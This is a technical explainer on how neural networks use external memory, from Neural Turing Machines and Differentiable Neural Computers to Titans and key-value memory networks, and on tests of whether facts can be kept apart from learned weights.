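# Neural networks with external memory: how key-value and graph stores separate facts from learned weights

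## What does it mean to keep facts outside a network's weights?

A neural network with external memory looks up some of its information in a separate memory while it runs, instead of relying entirely on its weights, the numbers set by training. The memory may be a small matrix that the network fills as it reads, or a database with tens of millions of facts. Ideally, the network handles language and reasoning while the memory supplies the facts, so a person can correct or delete a fact by editing one entry, without retraining anything. Showing that a network keeps facts separate in this way takes some work, because it can learn a fact in its weights even when the memory also contains it.

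### Weights and gradient descent

A neural network turns an input into an output by combining it with a very large set of numbers, called weights, through many rounds of multiplication and addition. The weights start out random. The training procedure feeds in an example, calculates a score for how wrong the output is, called the loss, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. After enough examples, training stops and the weights normally stay fixed.

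A language model trains on text, and its task is to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The usual measure of how well it does is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random among eight tokens.

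The training objective does not distinguish facts from grammar. The loss falls when the network assigns a higher probability to "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in", or to a noun after "the", and gradient descent makes both improvements by adjusting the same set of weights. Anyone who later wants to change only the fact about Curie has no obvious subset of weights to edit.

### The soft read

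An external memory stores facts outside the network's weights. Each entry has a key, which is used to find the entry, and a value, which is its content. The rest of the network (the backbone) produces a query, matches it against the keys and gets values back. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare the keys to the index of a book, which leads a reader to the page that contains the information.

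In most of these systems queries and keys are vectors, that is, lists of numbers, and the dot product $q\cdot k_i$ measures how well the query matches key $i$. The network then reads all the entries at once:

$$w_i = \mathrm{softmax}(q\cdot k_i) = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The $w_i$ are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of all the values. This is a soft read. (The $w_i$ are not weights in the trained sense, since the network computes them afresh for every query. "Shares" is a safer word for them.)

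Suppose the query is $q=(2,0)$ and the memory holds three entries with keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ and values 10, 20 and 30. The dot products are 2, 0 and −2, which give shares of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the output is about 11.5. If the first value changes from 10 to 40, the same query returns about 37.5. Much of the interest in these systems comes from this ability to change the output without changing any trained weight.

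A simpler design would return only the best match, here exactly 10, but it would be hard to train. A slight change to a key would either make no difference or switch the choice to another entry, so gradient descent couldn't determine which way to adjust the key. With a soft read, every entry affects the output. Raising the first value by 1 raises the output by 0.867, and small changes to the query or the keys shift the shares smoothly, so training can adjust whatever produced them. Gershman and colleagues add that picking the maximum is fragile, because a little noise can cause the network to return the wrong entry.

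Because a soft read blends all the entries, editing one entry also changes reads aimed at the others. A query of $(0,2)$, aimed at the second entry, returned 20.0 before the edit and returns 23.2 after it, because the edited entry has a share of about 0.107 in that read too. Doubling the query to $(0,4)$ sharpens the match and cuts this leak from 3.2 to about 0.5, but a soft read never removes it entirely.

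Each read is called a hop, and the result of one hop can form the query for the next. Transformers use attention to move information between positions in a text. Attention is a soft read in which the dot products are divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension.

### Facts in ordinary weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each position in the text separately and hold about two-thirds of the weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted these layers as memories and wrote each one as $FF(x)=f(x\cdot K^{\top})\cdot V$, where $K$ and $V$ are matrices of trained weights and $f$ is typically a function that sets negative numbers to zero. If softmax replaces $f$, this is the soft read above, with the rows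 of $K$ as keys and the rows of $V$ as values. To see what the keys respond to, they sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text ending in "substitutes" in a low layer or text about television shows in a high one. But a layer's prediction was usually a blend of hundreds of entries. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 entries, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was one that no single entry would have made.

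The key-value description also fits far more than feed-forward layers. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applies it to any linear layer that gradient descent has trained. At training step $n$, gradient descent adds to the weight matrix the product of that step's input $x_n$ and an error signal $e_n$. The final matrix is therefore $W = W_0 + \sum_n x_n^{\top} e_n$, and the output for a new input $x$ is

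$$xW = xW_0 + \sum_n (x\cdot x_n)\, e_n$$

The second term is a key-value read without the softmax, where the keys are the training inputs and the values are the errors. So being a key-value memory in this mathematical sense is not evidence that facts are separable. Training has summed all the entries into one matrix, without marking where one ends and the next begins.

Recent experiments cast further doubt on the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" for each of two 8-billion-parameter models. They searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer correctly. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 and eight in Qwen3, often with gaps between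 them. In 80.1% and 82.7% of cases, respectively, the search also found a second set of layers that would work. They call the view that facts sit in specific layers "simplistic and misleading", though they grant that the models may never use the alternative sets in normal operation.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) re-examined "knowledge neurons", individual feed-forward units that earlier work had identified as the storage sites of particular facts. A replication on 20 prompts found largely the same units regardless of the fact. Setting the top 20 units to zero raised, rather than lowered, the probability of the correct answer, by 8 percentage points on average. The units strongly influenced the answer without storing it. The sample is small, but the distinction between influence and storage applies to every experiment that works by switching components off.

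### Three kinds of memory

Systems that add an explicit memory differ mainly in who writes the entries, and when.

- A working memory is a matrix or small network that the model writes and reads while it processes one input, as in the Neural Turing Machine. It holds what the current input contained, and general knowledge stays in the weights.
- An external store is a collection of entries outside the weights: passages of text, stored vectors or facts from a graph. People or programs can add, change and delete entries without any training.
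- A memory table is a very large table of learned vectors inside the model, of which the model reads only a few rows per token. Some tables select the rows by n-gram, meaning the last two or three tokens of the text. Training sets the contents.

A memory can be more or less external to a network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, moved a memory table of 100 billion parameters from the graphics processor to the computer's ordinary memory, which reduced the model's speed by at most 2.8%. The table is stored outside the network, but it is still part of what the network learned, because gradient descent wrote every row and no row has a label that a person could read and correct. A plain-text store is the most external, since anyone can read and rewrite its entries. Stored vectors are in between, because a program can delete one, but only the network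 that computed it can make much use of it.

External stores often hold facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A triple fits the key-value scheme directly, with subject and relation as the key and the object as the value. Triples that share an entity are linked, so adding (Warsaw, capital of, Poland) creates a path from Marie Curie to Poland. A set of triples therefore forms a knowledge graph, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled links. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) built the largest such store in this section. They extracted 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia text and trained small language models to look them up. They note that facts about entities are only part of what a model learns. There is no equally simple format for explanations,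 such as why a treaty failed.

### The removal test and the swap test

Two experiments can show whether a system's facts are in its external memory, though both can give misleading results. In the removal test, researchers turn the memory off and check whether factual recall fails while other abilities survive. In the swap test, they change one entry and check whether the answers that depend on it change while all others stay the same.

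Zhao and colleagues ran a removal test on a model with 382 million parameters. Without the database, its score on FactScore (the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports) fell from 31.9 to 12.8, slightly below the 14.0 of an ordinary model of the same size and training text. That drop is consistent with a clean separation of facts from weights. The separation looks less complete on T-REx, a test of completing short factual statements, where the model got 58.1% right with the database and 38.5% without it, against 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of the correct answers without the database may be guesses that the wording makes easy, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights. These scores would be hard to interpret without the ordinary model's, so a removal test that lacks such a comparison is much weaker. Even if a model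 recalled nothing without its database, there would be some doubt about whether its weights held no facts, because a model that always had a database in training has had little practice at answering without one.

A model may also fail on factual questions because the missing part did something other than store facts. When Cheng and colleagues turned off their model's memory table, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual benchmarks, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They take this as evidence that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. They also warn that the model had never run without the table during training, so its later layers were receiving a kind of input they hadn't been trained on. If the table mostly helped to assemble names like "Princess of Wales" into a usable form, performance on factual questions might drop in much the same way even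 if the facts were stored elsewhere. The smaller drop in reading comprehension makes general breakage an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the table mainly assembles names.

The swap test has a longer record, mostly from experiments that put the altered fact in the prompt, which is also where many text stores deliver what they retrieve. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". Counting only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, they defined a memorisation ratio

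$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ how often it gives the substitute. A model trained on news questions reverted to the original answer up to 75% of the time, and in a separate comparison the ratio rose with model size.

A model can fail a swap test without recalling the old fact from its weights, however. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented people, places and dates while keeping the structure of the text and the questions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models scored lower, by as much as 15.7% on one type of question. Their wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones, so the unfamiliar names made their reasoning worse in some other way.

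The wording of a question also affects how often a model answers from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts that state a false fact and then ask about it. Rephrasing only the question, with the same model and false statement, changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. A low rate did not always show that a model favoured the prompt over its memory. Several smaller models almost never gave the true author of a book because they had never learned who wrote it.

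More capable models easily pass a test that swaps a stored entry for a contradictory one, but they can do so while the original fact is still in their weights. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models a single sentence contradicting a fact, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge instead, with the false sentence still in place, the rate across five models dropped to between 6% and 71%, so the models evidently still had answers of their own. A successful swap therefore shows that the entry controls the answer under that prompt. To learn whether the fact has left the weights, an experimenter has to ask again with the entry removed.

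## How does a network learn to write to a memory as well as read it?

In the swap tests above, people wrote the entries and the network only had to read them. A network with a working memory writes its own entries as it processes the input, and its training examples don't show what to store or where to put it. The only feedback is on the final answer, which may come hundreds of steps after the write that mattered. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) addresses this by making the write as soft as the read, so that each write can change every slot to some degree. Gradients can then flow from an error in the answer back through the read and the stored numbers to the write that put them there.

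### The Neural Turing Machine

A Neural Turing Machine consists of a memory matrix, whose rows serve as slots, and a controller, which is the backbone under another name. The controller is often a recurrent network, meaning one that takes in its input step by step and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. At every step it produces an output, along with the numbers that control reading and writing. Both operations begin by giving each slot a share, which the machine calculates in four stages:

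1. Match by content. The controller emits a query $k$, and the machine compares it with each slot $M(i)$ by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The shares are $w^c(i)=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\cos(k,M(i)))$. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with $\beta=1$ the best match could outweigh the worst by a factor of only $e^2$, or about 7. The controller can make the match sharper by emitting a larger $\beta$.
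2. Blend with the previous shares. A gate $g$ between 0 and 1 gives $w^g = g\,w^c+(1-g)\,w_{t-1}$. At $g=0$ the machine ignores the content match and keeps the shares from the previous step.
3. Shift. The controller emits a distribution $s$ over small moves, such as −1, 0 and +1, and the shares move along the rows: $\tilde w(i)=\sum_j w^g(j)\,s(i-j)$.
4. Sharpen. A shift distribution of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 spreads a single share of 1 over three slots, and repeated shifts would smear it across the memory. The machine therefore raises each share to a power $\gamma\ge1$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With $\gamma=2$ the three shares become about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

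The machine uses the blend and the shift because some tasks need an address that doesn't depend on what the slot contains. For example, a procedure that multiplies $x$ by $y$ has to find both numbers whatever their values are. Shifting also lets the machine step through a list one slot at a time.

Once it has the shares, the machine reads by taking the usual weighted average of the slots. To write, it first erases and then adds:

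$$M_t(i)=M_{t-1}(i)\,\big(1-w_t(i)\,e_t\big)+w_t(i)\,a_t$$

Here $e_t$ is an erase vector with elements between 0 and 1, $a_t$ is the vector to add, and multiplication is element by element. Suppose a slot holds (8, 5), and the right update would replace the 8 with a 2 and leave the 5 alone. The controller emits $e=(1,0)$ and $a=(2,0)$ and gives the slot a share of 0.9. Erasing leaves (0.8, 5), and adding makes it (2.6, 5). If the remaining share of 0.1 falls on a neighbouring slot that holds (6, 4), that slot becomes (5.6, 4). The first slot should hold 2 rather than 2.6, and the neighbour should not have changed. Soft reads also mix slots together, but the errors from a soft write stay in the memory and affect later reads.

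The machine learned from examples of inputs and outputs alone to copy sequences, sort them and recall the item that followed a given one. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines*, later trained one that could accurately copy sequences six times as long as any it was trained on, which suggests it had learned a procedure for copying.

### What the Differentiable Neural Computer added

The Neural Turing Machine couldn't track which memory slots were in use, free a slot, or stop one block of data from overlapping another. Whenever it jumped to a distant slot, it lost the order of what it had written. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) introduced a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), with a mechanism for each problem.

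Usage-based allocation tracks how much each slot is in use with a number between 0 and 1, called its usage. Writing to a slot raises its usage, and after a read the controller can lower it to release the slot. For a new write, the DNC sorts the slots from least to most used and gives each one a share equal to 1 minus its usage, multiplied by the usages of all the slots before it. With usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all the write goes to the least used slot. In one test, a DNC with ten slots copied a series of sequences totalling 50 vectors by releasing each slot immediately after reading it.

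A temporal link matrix $L$ records the order of writing. The entry $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if the DNC wrote slot $i$ straight after slot $j$. Multiplying the current shares by $L$ shifts them to the slots written next, and multiplying by its transpose shifts them to the slots written just before. The DNC can therefore replay a list in order even when its items are scattered across the memory. Each read blends content matching with a step forwards and a step backwards along these links.

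### Routes on the London Underground

The best-known DNC experiments used graphs. Graves and colleagues generated random graphs, labelled the nodes and links with random numbers, and fed each graph to the network as an unordered list of triples, followed by a question. They began training with tiny graphs and short questions and moved on to harder ones as the network succeeded. They then tested the trained networks, without further training, on two new graphs: a map of central London's Underground interchange stations with 84 links, and an invented family tree with 54.

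| Task | Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal, Underground | Where does this seven-step list of lines lead? | 98.8% |
| Shortest path, Underground | What is the quickest route between stations four steps apart? | 55.3% |
| Inference, family tree | Who is Freya's maternal great uncle? | 81.8% |

The researchers also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory), then the standard recurrent network, which has no separate memory matrix. The best LSTM they found in an extensive search averaged only 37% accuracy on the first and easiest lesson of the traversal task after almost two million training examples. The differentiable neural computers (DNCs) finished all the lessons after about one million. The LSTM was a fair baseline for 2016, but the comparison shows only that a DNC beats a network that has to store the whole graph in a single vector, updated at each step. Transformers,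 which can access every triple directly, appeared the following year.

The experiments are still among the clearest demonstrations that a network can keep facts apart from its weights. Every training graph had new random labels and connections, so memorising one would not have helped with the next. Training was in effect a long series of swap tests, in which the loss could fall only if the answers followed the entries in memory. Graves and colleagues also tracked the DNC's reads and writes. As the DNC received the map, it wrote each triple to its own slot. When it answered a traversal question, one read head followed the temporal links to fetch the instructions in order, and another looked up the stations by content. In the last step of one example, the query decoded to a triple with the destination missing, and the slot it retrieved held the complete triple, ending at Tottenham Court Road.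 When they changed the number of slots in a DNC trained with 256, without retraining it, the size of graph it could handle rose and fell with the number of slots.

The weights did hold some knowledge in the family-tree task. "Maternal great uncle" stands for a fixed chain of simpler relations, which the network never received as input. It had to learn the meanings of 400 such labels from its errors in training, so those meanings are in the weights, while the facts about Freya and her relatives are in the memory. This division is sensible for many purposes because a relation means the same thing in every family, but editing a memory slot could not correct a wrong definition of "great uncle".

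The low score on shortest paths probably has more to do with the difficulty of the search than with storage. The same kind of network could retrieve individual links from the same map almost perfectly, but finding the shortest route requires searching through many possible ones. The memory was also temporary, so a DNC would need all 84 links as input again to answer a question about the Underground the next day.

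### Why these designs did not grow

The graph experiments used at most 512 slots, and Graves and colleagues wrote that real-world data would need thousands or millions. Training was one obstacle to scaling up. They had to use gradually harder lessons in every experiment except one on short stories, and they limited the size of the gradients to keep training stable. Aleš attributes the difficulty of training Neural Turing Machines to their depth when unrolled over time, because an error signal has to travel back through every step between the answer and the write. Other programmers struggled to reproduce the results. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) lists several public versions whose gradients sometimes stopped being valid numbers, which made training fail. It also found that success depended heavily on the memory's starting values, which is a concern for a design meant to work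 on new problems.

Soft reads and writes also take a lot of computation, because they touch every slot at every step. Training adds to this, since a straightforward program has to keep a copy of the whole memory for each step to trace errors back. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) measured the time and memory used over a sequence of 100 steps. A Neural Turing Machine needed about 30 MiB of computer memory with 64 slots and 29 GiB with 64,000. With a million slots, a single forward and backward pass took 12 seconds. The DNC's link matrix adds an entry for every pair of slots, or a trillion entries for a million slots, although Graves and colleagues found that a sparse approximation worked about as well.

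Rae and colleagues reduced the time and memory needed with a design called Sparse Access Memory. It reads only the four or eight slots closest to the query, which it finds with a search index instead of checking every slot. It writes either to the slots it has just read or to the one that has gone unused for longest. For training, it records only the changes at each step and undoes them one by one as it works backward through the sequence. The pass with a million slots took 7 milliseconds instead of 12 seconds, and the 100-step sequence with 64,000 slots needed 7.8 MiB instead of 29 GiB, not counting the external memory itself. The sparse model learned copying about as well as the soft models and did better on sorting and recall. After training on recall sequences of up to 10,000 items, it handled sequences of 200,000.

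Sparse access doesn't remove the third obstacle, that the steps have to run in order. The network can't read at step 500 until it has finished writing at step 499, and modern processors are fast only when they can do thousands of operations at once. A transformer avoids this problem by keeping the key and value of every token in the text instead of choosing what to write, so it can process all the positions in parallel during training. The need to run steps in order seems the most likely reason that the field moved on, though no experiment isolates it from the other two obstacles. Transformers avoid that need, but their memory grows with the length of the text, and the total work of attention grows with the square of that length.

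### Writing to the weights of a small network

Researchers have since looked for a memory that stays the same size however long the text is and can still be trained in parallel. The simplest version adds the product of each new key and value to one matrix, $M_t=M_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$, and reads the matrix by multiplying it by a query. This is linear attention, or attention without the softmax. Gradient descent produces the same kind of sum of products in an ordinary layer's weights. Over a long text, the matrix overfills and the stored key-value pairs interfere with one another.

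Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replaced the matrix with a small neural network $\mathcal{M}$ that keeps training while the model is in use. For each token the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and it measures how badly the memory predicts the value from the key:

$$\ell_t=\lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

It then takes one step of gradient descent on the weights of $\mathcal{M}$:

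$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell_t,\qquad \mathcal{M}_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1}+S_t$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory's prediction is far off. The step size $\theta_t$ works as a gate on writing. The momentum term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries forward some of the last step, so the tokens just after a surprising one also change the memory, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks all the old weights to make room. The model calculates $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from each token. To read, it passes a query through $\mathcal{M}$ without changing its weights. Ordinary training sets the rest of the model, including the parts that produce keys, values, queries and gates, and those weights stay fixed in use.

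Suppose the memory is a single weight of 0.5, and the new pair has key 2 and value 3. The memory predicts 1, so the error is −2 and the gradient of the squared error is $2\times(-2)\times 2=-8$. With a step size of 0.1 and no momentum or forgetting, the weight rises to 1.3 and the prediction for key 2 improves to 2.6. If the same pair comes again, the weight rises by only 0.16, because the prediction is already close to 3. But the first update also changes the prediction for key 1 from 0.5 to 1.3, though nothing in the text concerned that key. A network with thousands of weights can keep pairs apart more easily, but each write still changes weights that other pairs share.

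To train in parallel, Titans splits the text into chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk from the memory as it stood when the chunk began. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning, explains that larger chunks run faster but make updates less accurate, because the updates start from an out-of-date memory.

Behrouz and colleagues tested models of up to 760 million parameters, most of which combined the memory with attention over nearby text. In one test, the model must retrieve a detail hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. On the version that was hardest for earlier fixed-size memories, three of them scored 0% at a length of 16,000 tokens. The Titans memory scored 80.6% on its own and 95.2% in its best combination with attention. Removing the forgetting term lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 85.6%, and replacing the small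 network with a plain matrix lowered it to 85.3%.

Later designs vary what the gradient steps update and how often. In *Nested Learning* (2025), a memory that also generates its own learning signals feeds a series of blocks that update at different rates. *Memory Caching* (2026) saves copies of the memory while processing the text, which improves recall but means the memory no longer has a fixed size. *MoNe* (2026) attaches a memory to each layer of a frozen language model and updates it segment by segment. *GradMem* (2026) keeps all the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to write into a few extra vectors at the start of the input, a partial return to storing memory in slots.

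### Do these memories store and retrieve?

Google released no code with the Titans paper, so in *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model from its description and had to fill in several missing details. In a film-recommendation test, adding the memory to attention raised the average of one divided by the rank of the right film from 0.34 to 0.44, just short of an established system. On filling in hidden words, the full model scored 5.51%, against 5.23% without the memory and 5.58% for an ordinary transformer. When they froze everything except the memory and let it keep updating through 50 passes over new text, performance barely changed. These were small models reading chunks of 32 to 128 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about very long texts. But they suggest that a memory of this kind can't absorb new material usefully unless the rest of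 the model has learned to work with it.

Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, had more success with a frozen model, apparently because they trained the added parts to suit it. (Behrouz is also the lead author of *Titans*, so this isn't an independent test.) They limited attention in the first four layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to short segments and gave those layers memories to make up for the lost context. On questions that require finding several hidden items at once, accuracy was 96.5% at 4,000 tokens but fell to 34.5% at 32,000, where the original model scored 83.5%. With the segments but no memories, the model scored zero at every length. The later layers could still attend to the whole text, so the zero mostly shows that limiting attention broke the early layers. The memories may have repaired those layers' processing as much as they stored the items.

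*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately in a very small Titans model given 10, 25 or 50 facts. The model fitted all of them during storage, but produced the right one on request only 0–40% of the time, depending on the number of facts, and picked it from a list 45–85% of the time. The rival store that the paper proposes, which uses exact lookup, scored 100%. A larger Titans model might well do better, but poor recall after successful storage would be expected when facts share weights.

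Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, question whether such memories store their key-value pairs at all. They studied two related designs with public code, LaCT for text and 3D scenes and ViTTT for images. First they reversed the sign of the update, so that each step made the memory worse at predicting values from keys, and retrained the models from scratch. LaCT's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Then they read the memory with the current token's key instead of its query, and perplexity was 16.18. With extra gradient steps at run time, the memory fit its pairs better but the model performed worse.

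Their explanation is that the whole procedure amounts to linear attention with different keys and values from the ones in the loss. Reversing the sign of the update reverses the sign of the effective values, and the rest of the model can learn to compensate. They expect the same to hold for Titans, which meets the assumptions of their proof, but they haven't tested it. "Not memorisation" seems too strong a conclusion, because linear attention is still a sum of key-value products and can carry information from earlier text. Perplexity is also an insensitive measure of recall here, since most tokens can be predicted without recalling a distant detail. The results do undermine the assumption that the memory contains the pairs that the update rule appears to write.

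The evidence also conflicts on whether the memory needs to be a multi-layer network. Behrouz and colleagues found that deeper memories gave lower perplexity, but *Modular TTT* (2026) found no gain from depth. It suggests this is because, when a memory multiplies two layers, many pairs of layers store the same thing but respond differently to an update. For example, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 both equal 6, but the same small gradient step changes the second product nearly three times as much as the first. Training then has to find a good way to split the memory between layers as well as the right contents. In *ParaTTT* (2026), an earlier multi-layer design needed more resources to train than Gated DeltaNet, which uses a matrix, and was little better at recall, although the paper's own multi-layer design beat it on two recall tests. *Tasklets* (2026) compared 24 architectures under the same conditions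 and found that attention and some matrix memories did well on recall and copying. Those matrix memories use the delta rule, which is the Titans update with a single layer and no momentum or forgetting, so the simple version may provide much of the benefit.

### Why a weight memory is harder to inspect

Graves and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 40,000 written vectors to find out what a DNC had stored, and it could then decode a slot's contents as a triple. Slots can hold more than facts. In a puzzle about moving blocks, a similar classifier could read the DNC's first move from memory with 89% accuracy, long before the network made it, compared with 17% for guessing based on how common each move was. Still, an experimenter at least knows where to look, and can overwrite one slot to see which answers change.

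A Titans memory has no such places. Each write can change all of its weights, and the forgetting term then scales down every earlier write together. Subtracting one fact afterwards wouldn't cleanly undo it, because each later gradient depended on the weights that the fact had changed. If Liu and colleagues are right, an experimenter also can't rely on the keys and values in the update rule as a record of the memory's contents. The dependable way to correct a fact is to change the text and rerun the model from that point.

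## How does a key-value memory answer a question?

The Neural Turing Machine had to learn what to write to its memory. Three designs from 2014 to 2016 instead put each sentence of a story, or each fact in a database, into its own slot, so that training could focus on reading. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but current language models still use the same method of reading.

### Memory Networks

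In one of the test stories in *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), Joe picks up some milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. The network stores each sentence as it arrives. To answer "Where is the milk now?", it scores every stored sentence $m_i$ against the question $x$ and takes the best. It then scores them all again, this time against the question and the first sentence together:

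$$o_1=\arg\max_i\, s(x,m_i),\qquad o_2=\arg\max_i\, s([x,m_{o_1}],m_i)$$

The score $s$ is a dot product of learned vectors. The first hop finds "Joe left the milk" and the second finds "Joe travelled to the office". A final step scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and both sentences, and "office" gets the highest score.

Gradient descent can't train a hard choice like this from the answers alone, so the training data also needed labels for the sentences that supported each answer. Training pushed the scores of those sentences above the scores of the others. With these labels, the two-hop network correctly answered 99.9% of the harder questions about people and objects. A one-hop version correctly answered 44.4% and an LSTM 29.0%, though the LSTM was trained without the labels.

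The network could also answer questions about names it had never seen in training, such as Bilbo and Frodo, if it represented each unknown word by the words around it. Because writing to memory needs no training, *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) could add facts extracted from the web to a network's memory after training had finished.

The largest memory that Weston and colleagues tried held 14 million triples, so scoring every slot was slow. Scoring only the triples with words similar to those in the question cut the candidates to about 177,000 and lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, only from 0.82 to 0.80.

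### Learning what to read from answers alone

Few real datasets label the facts behind each answer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for labels by replacing the single best match with a soft read. Two trained matrices turn each sentence into a vector $m_i$ for matching and a vector $c_i$ for reading. The question becomes the first query, $u^1$. Hop $k$ matches $u^k$ against the $m_i$, averages the $c_i$ accordingly and adds the result, $o^k$, to the query:

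$$u^{k+1}=u^k+o^k$$

After the last hop, a final layer turns the query into a probability for each possible answer. During training, the error in the answer can flow back through every hop, so the network can learn which sentences to read. In one story, John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway. When asked where the milk is, the network gave the sentence about taking the milk a share of 0.88 in the first hop and 1.00 in the second. In the third hop, it gave the sentence about the hallway a share of 1.00.

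Training was less reliable without the labels. Results on some tasks depended on the random starting weights, so the researchers trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. It also helped to leave the softmax out of the memory layers at first and restore it later. On a simple induction task, this cut the error from over 50% to 1.6%.

### Separate keys and values

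Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, let the designer put different content in the key and the value. Their network answers a question $x$ in three steps:

1. Select candidates. An ordinary word index finds the slots whose keys share at least one word with the question, ignoring words that occur 1,000 times or more.
2. Address the keys. The query is $q_1=A\Phi_X(x)$, where $\Phi_X$ lists the words in the question and $A$ is a trained matrix that turns the list into a vector. Each candidate key gets a share $p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(q_1\cdot A\Phi_K(k_i))$.
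3. Read the values. The output is their weighted average, $o=\sum_i p_i\,A\Phi_V(v_i)$.

The network then forms a new query, $q_2=R_1(q_1+o)$, where $R_1$ is another trained matrix, and repeats the second and third steps. Each further hop has its own matrix. After $H$ hops, the network picks the candidate answer $y_j$ that best matches the final query:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_j\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(q_{H+1}\cdot B\Phi_Y(y_j)\big)$$

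Training adjusts $A$, $B$ and the $R$ matrices, using only questions and their correct answers.

Suppose the question is "Where was the director of Blade Runner born?", the memory holds four triples, and the network has learned to match "director" with "directed by". For simplicity, each name or relation counts as one term, and each term that the query shares with a key adds 3 to the dot product.

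| Key | Value | Share, first hop | Share, second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade Runner, directed by | Ridley Scott | 0.870 | 0.003 |
| Blade Runner, starred | Harrison Ford | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| Ridley Scott, born in | South Shields | 0.043 | 0.917 |
| Harrison Ford, born in | Chicago | 0.043 | 0.077 |

The first key shares two terms with the question and the others share one, so the first hop returns mostly "Ridley Scott". $R_1$ then has to remove "Blade Runner" and "directed by" from the query. If they stayed when "Ridley Scott" was added, the first slot would again get the largest share, 0.56, against 0.38 for Scott's birthplace. If $R_1$ removes those two terms and keeps the rest, the second hop gives the shares in the last column and returns mostly "South Shields". Changing the value in the first slot to another director would lead the second hop to that person's birthplace, with no change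 to the weights.

The first step could still make this fail in a large store. The network selects candidates only once, before it knows the director's name, so it can find the birthplace slots only through the word "born". If the store held the birthplaces of thousands of people, "born" would be too common to use for selecting candidates, and Scott's birthplace would not be among them.

Splitting keys from values helps because the words that make a fact easy to find are often not the answer. Triples already divide this way, and storing a reversed copy of each lets the memory answer questions such as "What did Ridley Scott direct?" For running text, Miller and colleagues used a window of seven words around each name as the key and the name itself as the value. They also stored each window a second time with the article's title as the value, since a sentence about Harrison Ford's role in a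 film often doesn't repeat the film's name.

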